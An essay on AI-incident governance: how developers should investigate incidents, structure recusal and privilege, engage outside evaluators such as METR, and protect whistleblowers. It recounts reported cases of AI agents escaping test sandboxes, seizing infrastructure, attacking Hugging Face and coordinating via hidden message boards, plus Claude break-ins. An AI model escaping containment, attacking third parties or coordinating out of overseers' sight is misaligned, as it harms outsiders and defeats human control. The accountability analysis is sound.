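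Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, would join the committee. The committee has much more power than an advisory panel. According to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026), it can require safety measures, including halting a release, and Kolter has testified in court that it formally requested delays to models twice.

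An OpenAI spokesperson said the committee oversaw the review of the Hugging Face incident (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). It is sensible for directors to oversee an inquiry, but the value of their oversight depends on whether they can hear from investigators without management present.

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, another campaign site. The two who don't are Kolter and Christiano, so the committee is probably more independent than the board it belongs to.

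Christiano's appointment also shows how narrow recusal (stepping out of a matter in which one has a stake) can be. Christiano also advises the US government on AI, and in that job will take no part in OpenAI matters or in any model evaluations. This protects the government's decisions, but OpenAI's committee needs its own rule for cases that involve a member's earlier work, such as training methods that Christiano helped to develop at OpenAI. After five years the risk looks small, but the committee should set that rule before a case arises.

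The Future of Life Institute could not establish for its index which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

### What companies say they allow

The Future of Life Institute asked companies about investigative powers in its winter 2025 survey. The questions concerned the whistleblowing function, meaning the people who receive and look into staff reports of wrongdoing. Companies chose the statement that fitted them best:

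- the function needs management's approval before it investigates;
- it can investigate on its own initiative, including senior management;
- it can do that and also hire outside experts without approval.

OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the last option. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, declined to answer the questions about whistleblowing.

These answers are encouraging, but they are the companies' own descriptions of their policies. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 survey, xAI had said that its investigative function needed management's approval, that human resources ran it and that it had no source of technical expertise. Either xAI rewrote its policy within a few months or somebody read the question differently. Outsiders can't tell which, because xAI does not publish the policy.

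A smaller question is whether OpenAI's function has a budget for outside experts. OpenAI said that the function could hire them without approval. But when asked how the function gets technical expertise, it selected only the authority to consult the company's own AI experts in confidence, and not a budget for hiring outside experts without management's approval. Whoever filled in the form may have thought that one answer covered both. Still, authority to hire is not much use without money, and a company should be able to say how much an investigator can spend without asking anyone.

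Another company said it had AI experts within its whistleblowing function. This is a better arrangement because, if the accused person runs the research department, investigators don't have to rely on experts who report to that person.

Of the five tests, the survey covers who can open a case and only touches on who can stop it. A company could truthfully choose the survey's strongest option and still let an executive set the investigator's bonus. The survey covers reports from staff, but an alert from a monitor normally goes to security or research staff, who may have none of these protections.

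### Compliance in charge, technical staff on loan

For serious cases, the main choice is between the safety team and compliance. Safety staff will understand the evidence but may be slow to suspect their own training methods. Compliance staff will ask who knew what and when, but they can judge only the evidence that experts show them. A compliance officer might not have noticed, as METR's specialists did, that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was incomplete.

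Expertise isn't always enough, however. The responders on 27 June understood what the agents were doing, but the test continued. Someone who knew less about hacking evaluations might have asked why agents that belonged in a sandbox were scanning the network.

A mixed arrangement, in which compliance owns the case and the technical departments lend it staff, gets most of the benefit of both. Compliance writes the questions, keeps the file, decides when to close the case and signs the findings. The borrowed researchers and engineers do the analysis and report to compliance until they have finished. Their usual managers should not write their performance reviews for that period.

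Lending staff to the investigation is only safe with recusal rules. People should stay off the case if they trained, tested or cleared the model, built the control that failed, report to anyone the investigators might criticise, or have a bonus that depends on the model's release. Recused people should not choose evidence, read drafts or edit findings, though investigators can still interview them as witnesses. The case owner should decide who is recused, because people are poor judges of their own conflicts of interest, and should record the reason for each decision.

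Gomez and colleagues want a cooling-off period before auditors check controls that they helped to design. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a way of resolving disputes in its protocols for outside assessors. Employees on loan to an investigation could work under similar rules. A fixed period is not enough by itself, though, because a researcher who designed a reward scheme two years ago still has a stake in it if the company still uses it.

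The strongest objection to strict recusal is that it may leave nobody who understands the model. This is a real risk at a company whose safety and training teams work closely together. The owner could borrow people who work on a different model, or use recused staff as witnesses and have someone else check their account. If neither is possible, the company needs outside help. It should not quietly waive the rule, even if the best-qualified person is also the most conflicted.

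The mixed arrangement is also slower, so it should not apply to everything. Security or safety staff should act alone in the first hours, to stop the activity and copy the records, and hand the case over within a day or so. They can keep the case if a model tried a forbidden login and failed. Compliance should take over when an incident has harmed outsiders, weights may have left the company, or someone reports an employee.

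### When a report accuses a research executive

The hardest case for this arrangement is a report against someone senior in research. In a hypothetical example, an engineer reports that a vice-president learned that agents were escaping their sandbox, ordered the training run to continue and had the warning removed from a review document. The safety teams answer to this vice-president, as they would under the structure that OpenAI announced in July. Such a reporting line is not unusual.

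| Test | Safety team investigates | Compliance investigates, under the chief executive | Compliance investigates, under a board committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open the case? | People who work for the accused | Compliance | Compliance |
| Who can stop it? | The accused | The chief executive | The committee |
| Who receives the findings? | The accused | The chief executive, who may have wanted the run to continue | The committee |
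| Who pays the investigators? | The accused | The chief executive | The chief executive, unless the committee controls their pay |
| Do they judge their own work? | Probably | Only if the borrowed staff worked on the run | Only if the borrowed staff worked on the run |

The safety team should not investigate. A compliance unit under the chief executive is a better choice, but the chief executive may depend on the accused or share the blame. In this case, compliance should report to the board committee, which should have to approve any change to the compliance head's pay or their dismissal. A rule that the investigating unit reports to someone above the most senior person named would cover most such cases. If the report names the chief executive or the head of compliance, the committee must handle it directly.

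The recusal rules bar everyone who works for the vice-president from the case, including all the safety teams and any advisory panel member who reports to the vice-president. Compliance therefore cannot use the people it expected to borrow.

The investigation can begin without technical experts. Security can copy documents and email on the first day without telling the vice-president, and a compliance officer can read them to find out whether the warning existed, who read it and who removed it. The company then needs experts to judge how serious the warning was and whether stopping the run would have prevented harm. These could be AI experts in the compliance function, technical evaluators in internal audit or outsiders whom the committee hires. A company that has none of these when the report arrives will be under pressure to ask the vice-president's own staff.

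The accused executive should be able to answer the allegations but should have no say in who investigates, what the investigators may see or when the run restarts. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's "research leaders" issued the statement defending its October dismissals, though this does not show who ran that inquiry. In a case against a research executive, the committee should sign the announcement of the result, since few employees would trust a verdict from the department under investigation.

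## When and on what terms to bring in outside investigators

Some cases need an outsider even when the company has capable staff with no conflict of interest. If an incident has harmed other people, they have little reason to take the developer's word about its own fault. An outsider is also needed when a report accuses an executive who controls most of the technical experts, or when the company's explanation keeps changing. For small incidents, bringing in outsiders usually isn't worthwhile, because briefing them often takes time from the staff who are fixing the problem.

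When to bring in outside investigators depends on their job. A forensic company is most useful on the first day, while logs and disk contents still exist. Researchers who study model behaviour can start a week later if someone has saved the transcripts. METR and Redwood Research reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening, nine days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. OpenAI was still investigating, and METR considers it very valuable to bring researchers in that early. A company will find it harder to settle on a convenient explanation while outsiders are reading the same transcripts.

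### Four kinds of outsider

| Outsider | What it can see | Whom it serves | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | Almost anything its client has, including email and interviews | The client, which may be the company or a board committee | Nothing, unless the client agrees |
| Forensic security company | Disk copies, network logs and account records | Whoever signs its contract, often the client's lawyers | Usually nothing without permission |
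| Research non-profit | Whatever its agreement with the developer lists | Its own mission, though it depends on developers for access | Its own findings, after the developer's redactions |
| Public body | Whatever the law lets it demand, plus what the developer volunteers | The public | Its findings, within the limits of the law |

A law firm is good at finding out which employees knew what, and a forensic company is good at tracing an intruder or a copied file, so suspected weight theft calls for both. Neither usually has people who can judge why a model behaved as it did. Research non-profits exist largely to fill that gap, but they can't compel anyone to answer questions.

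Public bodies vary a lot as outside investigators. A state attorney general can demand documents but wants to win a case, so the company will tell it only what it must. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A government testing institute has more technical knowledge and a friendlier relationship with developers, but it may be involved in the incident. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident that happened during its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, so it could not investigate that one independently.

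### What legal privilege protects

Legal privilege lets a company withhold certain communications and documents. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and the work-product rule covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A court can override the work-product rule if the other side has a strong enough need.

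Privilege rules protect communications and analysis, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a lawyer that an agent reached the internet, the company can withhold the conversation, but the engineer must still answer a question about the event in court. A company also cannot make an existing transcript privileged by sending it to a lawyer.

OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike to assist its outside counsel, probably so that legal privilege would cover CrowdStrike's work. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a case about an accountant working for a law firm, an appeal court held that privilege can extend to an expert whom a lawyer needs to advise a client. A forensic company's analysis may therefore be protected if the company reports to the lawyers, but almost certainly would not be if it reported to the head of security.

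US courts have not reliably let companies withhold breach reports in lawsuits. The retailer Target mostly succeeded in 2015. After thieves stole its customers' payment card data, it ran two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one to help its lawyers prepare for lawsuits. A federal court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the material from the lawyers' investigation, but made it hand over emails in which the chief executive had updated the board. In 2017 a court in California let the credit bureau Experian withhold a breach report that the security firm Mandiant had written for Experian's outside lawyers.

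In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give Mandiant's report on a 2019 hack to the customers who were suing. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant when the hacker took its customers' data, and its law firm then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2021 the law firm Clark Hill, which had also been hacked, told a court in Washington that it had run two investigations, as Target had. The judge found little sign that the investigation Clark Hill didn't claim was privileged had produced anything, noted that the firm had shared the supposedly privileged report with its IT staff and the FBI, and ordered it to hand that report over.

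Most of these decisions depended on whether the company would have produced much the same report if a lawsuit had been unlikely. To secure its servers, OpenAI had to know how agents had taken them over, so a claim of privilege over CrowdStrike's account of the facts might fail. A claim over CrowdStrike's help with OpenAI's legal exposure would be stronger. Privilege did not stop OpenAI from publishing a long technical report.

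A developer should run two tracks, as Target did. The case owner runs the factual track, and everyone writing for it should expect outsiders to read their work. The legal track has its own contract, budget and short list of readers. If lawyers run the whole investigation, they have a reason to tell the forensic company to write less down, which makes it harder for engineers to learn from the incident. Other outsiders are also kept away from the evidence, since a company that shows a lawyer's memo to a research non-profit probably gives up attorney-client privilege over it. Presumably for this reason, Anthropic doesn't let METR see legally privileged information. That is reasonable for real legal advice, but a company could abuse it by copying lawyers into embarrassing emails to keep them from investigators.

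### An inquiry published only in summary

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A committee of new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a short summary in March 2024. The firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, security or finances. OpenAI announced on the same day that Altman would rejoin the board.

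The summary did not describe what Altman had said or done to lose the directors' trust, so outsiders could not judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, later complained that OpenAI had given few specifics and had not released the report to its staff or the public.

This doesn't mean that WilmerHale did anything wrong. It worked for its client, and the client decided what to release. Private summaries are common in disputes between directors, and witnesses may speak more freely if they don't expect their words to be published. But a private summary would be a poor model for an incident that harmed outsiders. A developer that hires a law firm to investigate such an incident should agree with the firm at the start that it will write and sign a public version, with enough of the facts for readers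 to be able to dispute its conclusions.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had more freedom to publish than a law firm would, though OpenAI largely set the terms. They agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how far they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. METR had proposed questions close to the first six in a post about investigating misbehaving models, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

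OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It runs from the day agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory to the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. That is sensible for a history of the attack, but it excludes the earlier message boards and the later takeover of OpenAI's own machines. METR saw signs that a later wave of agents had rediscovered the main message board after 13 July and copied the earlier agents' method of signing messages cryptographically. It did not look further because this was out of scope.

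The agreement excluded much else:

- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
- how well the safeguards had worked, and how far the intruders had got;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good.

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm it. Its findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did but almost no evidence of whether OpenAI handled the incident well, though a casual reader could easily take them as both.

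METR's investigation was planned as two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited the researchers back twice, in early and mid-August, bringing the total to six days. Without the extra visits, METR would have had only about a fifth of the transcripts it eventually saw. The extensions reflect well on OpenAI, but METR had no right to them.

The main model was locked away, and METR could not search OpenAI's infrastructure itself, so it had to ask for data. OpenAI raised METR's analysis limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and lifted the hacking filters that had been interfering with its work. METR got most of what it asked for, but having to make requests shows the company what an investigator is looking for.

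METR took no fee from OpenAI, the company under investigation. It took only about $400,000 in free credits, which it used to run OpenAI's model on OpenAI's data. The credits were worth just over half a per cent of the roughly $71 million in donations that METR had recently raised in six months. They seem unlikely to have made its report kinder. Access, which only the developers can supply, matters much more to METR than money.

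METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public. It limited METR to 30 verbatim snippets of the agents' chains of thought in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. After OpenAI commented on the draft, METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. Investigators should let a company correct errors, but changes in emphasis can affect what readers conclude, and readers can't see the original.

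### Eight weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, is better on most of these points. It covers the four Claude break-ins and runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

METR's eight weeks with Anthropic are about 40 working days, nearly seven times what it had at OpenAI, and the incidents involve only seven runs. METR should have time to read those runs properly instead of leaving the work to AI agents. The wider set of transcripts matters more than the extra time, because METR can use it to check whether the behaviour was isolated, a question the OpenAI agreement ruled out. The weak point is that Anthropic could refuse an extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary,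 but both sides must agree to extend.

There is no sign yet that METR has published its findings. Its list of updates had no report on these incidents as of 23 November, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the Hugging Face report. If the eight weeks began when the two sides signed, they ended by 25 November at the latest. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but that was a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

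METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, shows how redaction can work when a lot of the evidence is secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts as a way to keep a roadmap from competitors who might speed up, and accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He's probably right that publishing the roadmap would be a mistake, but readers have to trust METR about the evidence and Anthropic about the need for secrecy.

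Outside reviewers' publication rights have improved quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic redacted nothing. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV reports in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that Anthropic cannot veto their findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. It adds that METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what is missing. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published.

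Customer data, model architecture and privileged material are off limits to the six independent evaluators at Anthropic. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries that details of its architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share them after an internal review when the stakes justify it. The six work separately from the METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

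### Is this independence?

The critics have mainly targeted a newer OpenAI programme. On 16 November OpenAI announced that the AI research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would place assessors inside the company. The terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised outsiders in September.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the case most strongly. OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they speak to. It can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and it gives each group different terms. Mother Jones also counts METR's two days, later six, after the Hugging Face incident as evidence of the same problem. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

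Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups assessing OpenAI seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

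A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project, a six-week review of OpenAI's tests of model alignment.

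The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects as a first step but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. Balesni recalled watching auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's promise.

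How much these complaints matter depends on what investigators are trying to find out. To learn why a model did something, they mostly need transcripts, checkpoints and training records, so a list of approved interviewees does limited harm. To learn why nobody acted on a warning, they need Slack messages and private conversations with junior staff, and an approved list makes the investigation nearly impossible. Someone who watched a manager dismiss an alert will not ask the company for permission to mention it, especially after seeing colleagues fired in a dispute about sharing information with outsiders.

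METR acknowledges that its position isn't ideal. It says that donations fund it, developers give it access and tokens, and it discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. In October it said that outside experimenters would ideally have the same access as an employee studying similar questions. It has also asked developers to allow prompt publication and private interviews with staff.

In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR wrote that it was aware, while investigating, that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. It said "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. METR stands by its substantive conclusions and thinks OpenAI set an excellent precedent.

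That was an honest thing to publish, and few auditors would have done it. It also confirms the critics' best point, which is that even if METR refuses a developer's money, it still depends on the developer's invitations to do this work. That dependence would create pressure even if every OpenAI employee behaved perfectly, and the pressure would probably affect a report's wording more than its facts. Readers should rely on METR's account of what the agents did, but be more cautious about treating an omission as a sign that nothing was wrong.

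### How accident investigators do it

In the United States, aviation dealt with a similar problem by putting a public body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in charge of investigating airliner crashes. The airline, the aircraft's manufacturer, the engine maker and the pilots' union can take part as "parties", but lawyers and insurers cannot represent them. Their engineers work in groups under an NTSB investigator to collect the facts. The parties can send the Board their view of the cause, but they take no part in its analysis or vote.

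A party to an investigation that breaks the rules can lose its place or its access to information. In 2018 the US National Transportation Safety Board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system because Tesla had published information about the crash before the Board had checked it. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. In 2024 the Board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after Boeing talked to reporters about the investigation into the in-flight blowout of a door plug on a 737 MAX 9.

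Several parts of the National Transportation Safety Board's party system would suit AI incidents. The company's engineers would still explain their system, since no outsider can do that as well, but they wouldn't control the conclusions. Parties with opposed interests would check each other. Hugging Face, for example, could have sat in the same working group as OpenAI and asked about the dates that OpenAI left out. US law also bars using the Board's accident reports in suits for damages. Similar protection would reduce a developer's need to keep everything under legal privilege, and victims could still use the facts to sue.

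An AI version of the Board should also be separate from any institute that tests models or approves their release. Congress moved the Board out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise regulators.

Some parts of air-crash investigation would not transfer easily to AI. A plane crash is public within minutes, but an AI incident may be known only to the company, so an investigation board would depend on companies being required to report incidents. Airliners must carry flight recorders that survive a crash, but nobody has set an equivalent standard for transcripts. Crash investigators can test a recovered part on a bench, but rerunning a frontier model takes the developer's computers and software. Few people can interpret a model's reasoning, and most of them work for developers or for groups such as METR.

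Anthropic prefers a comparison with banks, where regulators place examiners on site, but admits it is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. Until a public body has the power to investigate AI incidents, a developer can only give up some of its control in advance by contract.

### A set of contract terms

Suppose an agent escapes from a test and damages a hospital's computers. The developer brings in a research non-profit to find out what happened, under a contract that the board committee signs. These terms would avoid most of the problems above:

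| Subject | Term | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The investigator can ask how the incident began, why nobody stopped it and whether others like it exist. The company can add questions but not remove any. The dates start at the earliest related report in the company's register and end when the activity stopped. | An inquiry that stops just short of the company's own mistakes |
| Access | The investigator can search transcripts, network logs and the register directly, test a sealed copy of the model, read relevant staff messages and interview any willing employee in private. The company lists everything it withholds and gives a reason. | The company choosing the evidence and witnesses, or hiding ordinary records behind its lawyers |
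| Time | The investigator has 30 working days on site and can extend this once by another 30. It can come back to check facts until publication. | Ending with known gaps, or with errors nobody can check |
| Redaction | The company can remove only customer data, unfixed security weaknesses, legal advice and types of trade secret listed in the contract. It has ten working days to ask. A neutral reader settles disputes. | Treating embarrassment as a trade secret, and delay by endless review |
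| Publication | The investigator publishes within 30 days of finishing and does not need the company's approval. | A veto, or a report that never appears |
| Disagreement | The investigator can describe any dispute over scope, access or redactions, even if the company ends the contract early. The company can publish a reply. | A quiet dismissal, or silence that looks like approval |

Some of these would have changed the Hugging Face investigation. The register rule would have moved the start of the inquiry from 26 June to May or earlier. The return visits address the smaller problem that METR, after leaving the premises, could no longer confirm some details, such as which agent had written a passage it wanted to quote.

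The developer's best objection is that wide access increases the risk of a leak. Investigators are indeed attractive targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and later probed its systems, where it had accidentally left an entry point exposed. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Keeping all the evidence on the developer's premises and machines removes most of this risk, which is why the contract promises return visits instead of copies. The developer could also ask the individuals involved not to work for a competitor for a year.

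The neutral reader who rules on disputed cuts is the hardest person to find. A retired judge with a technical adviser might do, if both sides approve the choice before any dispute begins. The reader would see the passage and the company's reason for cutting it, and would decide only whether the passage fits one of the listed categories.

Developers should sign contracts with outside investigators before they have an incident. Negotiating during one takes days, when the company is most nervous. Under a standing contract with a forensic firm, however, a court may treat the firm's work as ordinary business and order the company to disclose it, as happened to Capital One. The lawyers should therefore have a separate contract for work that supports their legal advice.

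The commitment should also cover every incident that harms outsiders, whatever the last report said. The developer could name three approved non-profits and require the board committee to pick one each time. Investigators would then have much less reason to worry that a blunt report will keep outsiders out of the next case.

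## Protecting the people who report and the people who investigate

A contract can give outside investigators the right to interview any willing employee, but it can't make employees agree to talk. The person who reports a problem, the witnesses who explain it and the employee who deals with the investigators all work for a company that sets their pay, can dismiss them and may dislike the result.

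People who report problems often know about them long before an investigator does. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported this exchange, and twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives later described it in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also said OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

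Employees who work with outsiders are probably the most exposed to suspicion, because their job is to pass on information and almost any message can look like a leak afterwards.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's inquiry, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI dismissed all three at the start of October 2026.

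The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Balesni and Korbak had long argued that developers should keep models' chains of thought readable. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the July agents' logs, so he was both campaigning about OpenAI's model designs and investigating its agents.

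OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous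 meetings and fired them.

Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Forlini, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting. Wang says she asked for it to be removed nearly a year earlier. She opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and, by her account, reported it immediately.

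All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their statement that they made their outside contacts "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the top executives). They wrote that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak, and they feared OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR.

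OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said there had been a significant breach of trust, beyond what the letter covered. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising concerns, said the company had never dismissed anyone for that, and agreed with the letter about keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI adds that the three broke its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

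### What is not public

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke or who reviewed the decision before it took effect. It has not published its investigation's findings either. The company says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, which is normal and often kind to the people it dismisses. But these three say they want the reasons, which OpenAI could give them in writing without publishing anything.

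The evidence so far doesn't show whether this was retaliation. OpenAI may have found something serious that it can't describe without revealing a secret. Balesni has suggested a less sinister explanation, hoping that it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. Korbak says disappearing messages are basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If he's right, many OpenAI staff with no connection to safety groups must use them.

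OpenAI does have a good argument about those messages. What a company's staff tell an outside investigator is part of the investigation's record, and a company that expects lawsuits has to preserve relevant messages. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google had failed to do this because it let staff chats auto-delete after 24 hours. A liaison who uses disappearing messages also loses the best proof that they leaked nothing.

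The firings can discourage witnesses even if OpenAI was right. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong are safest avoiding outsiders altogether. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in the matter, but OpenAI could check his claim with an anonymous survey. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, which he described as sharing a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

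The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

Three days after that deadline, OpenAI announced its contracts with outside assessors. They included METR, so the researchers' worst fear did not come true. However, METR's first assessment covers only misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two sides have yet to agree the scope of another, on monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. thezvi notes that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. All three fired researchers criticised the terms, arguing that they make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR would have got more without the dispute. METR declined to comment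 to NPR on the dismissals.

### What California's law protects

The most relevant law is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers.

These "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading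 its developer's control.

The employee has to report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. METR is not on that list, so SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak's messages to Greenblatt. Balesni's discussions with a board member and a senior executive come closer to qualifying, but he would have needed reasonable cause to believe that hidden reasoning created a danger on that scale. Someone who reported the July attack would have had a similar problem, because the damage to Hugging Face seems to have been far below $1 billion. They would have had to argue that the next attack could be much worse.

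Employees are often safer reporting that the company broke its own rules. California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make misleading statements about it. Ignoring the framework is now a breach of the law, and California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports such a breach to a government agency or a manager.

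| Who reports | What California protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for critical safety risks | Reports of catastrophic risk or of any breach of the law | Reports to outside evaluators; public disclosure has no explicit protection |
| Any other employee | Reports of a breach of the law | Warnings about dangers that break no law |
| Contractor | Nothing under SB 53 | Everything, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |
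| Outside evaluator | Nothing under SB 53 | Reports to officials and help with government investigations |

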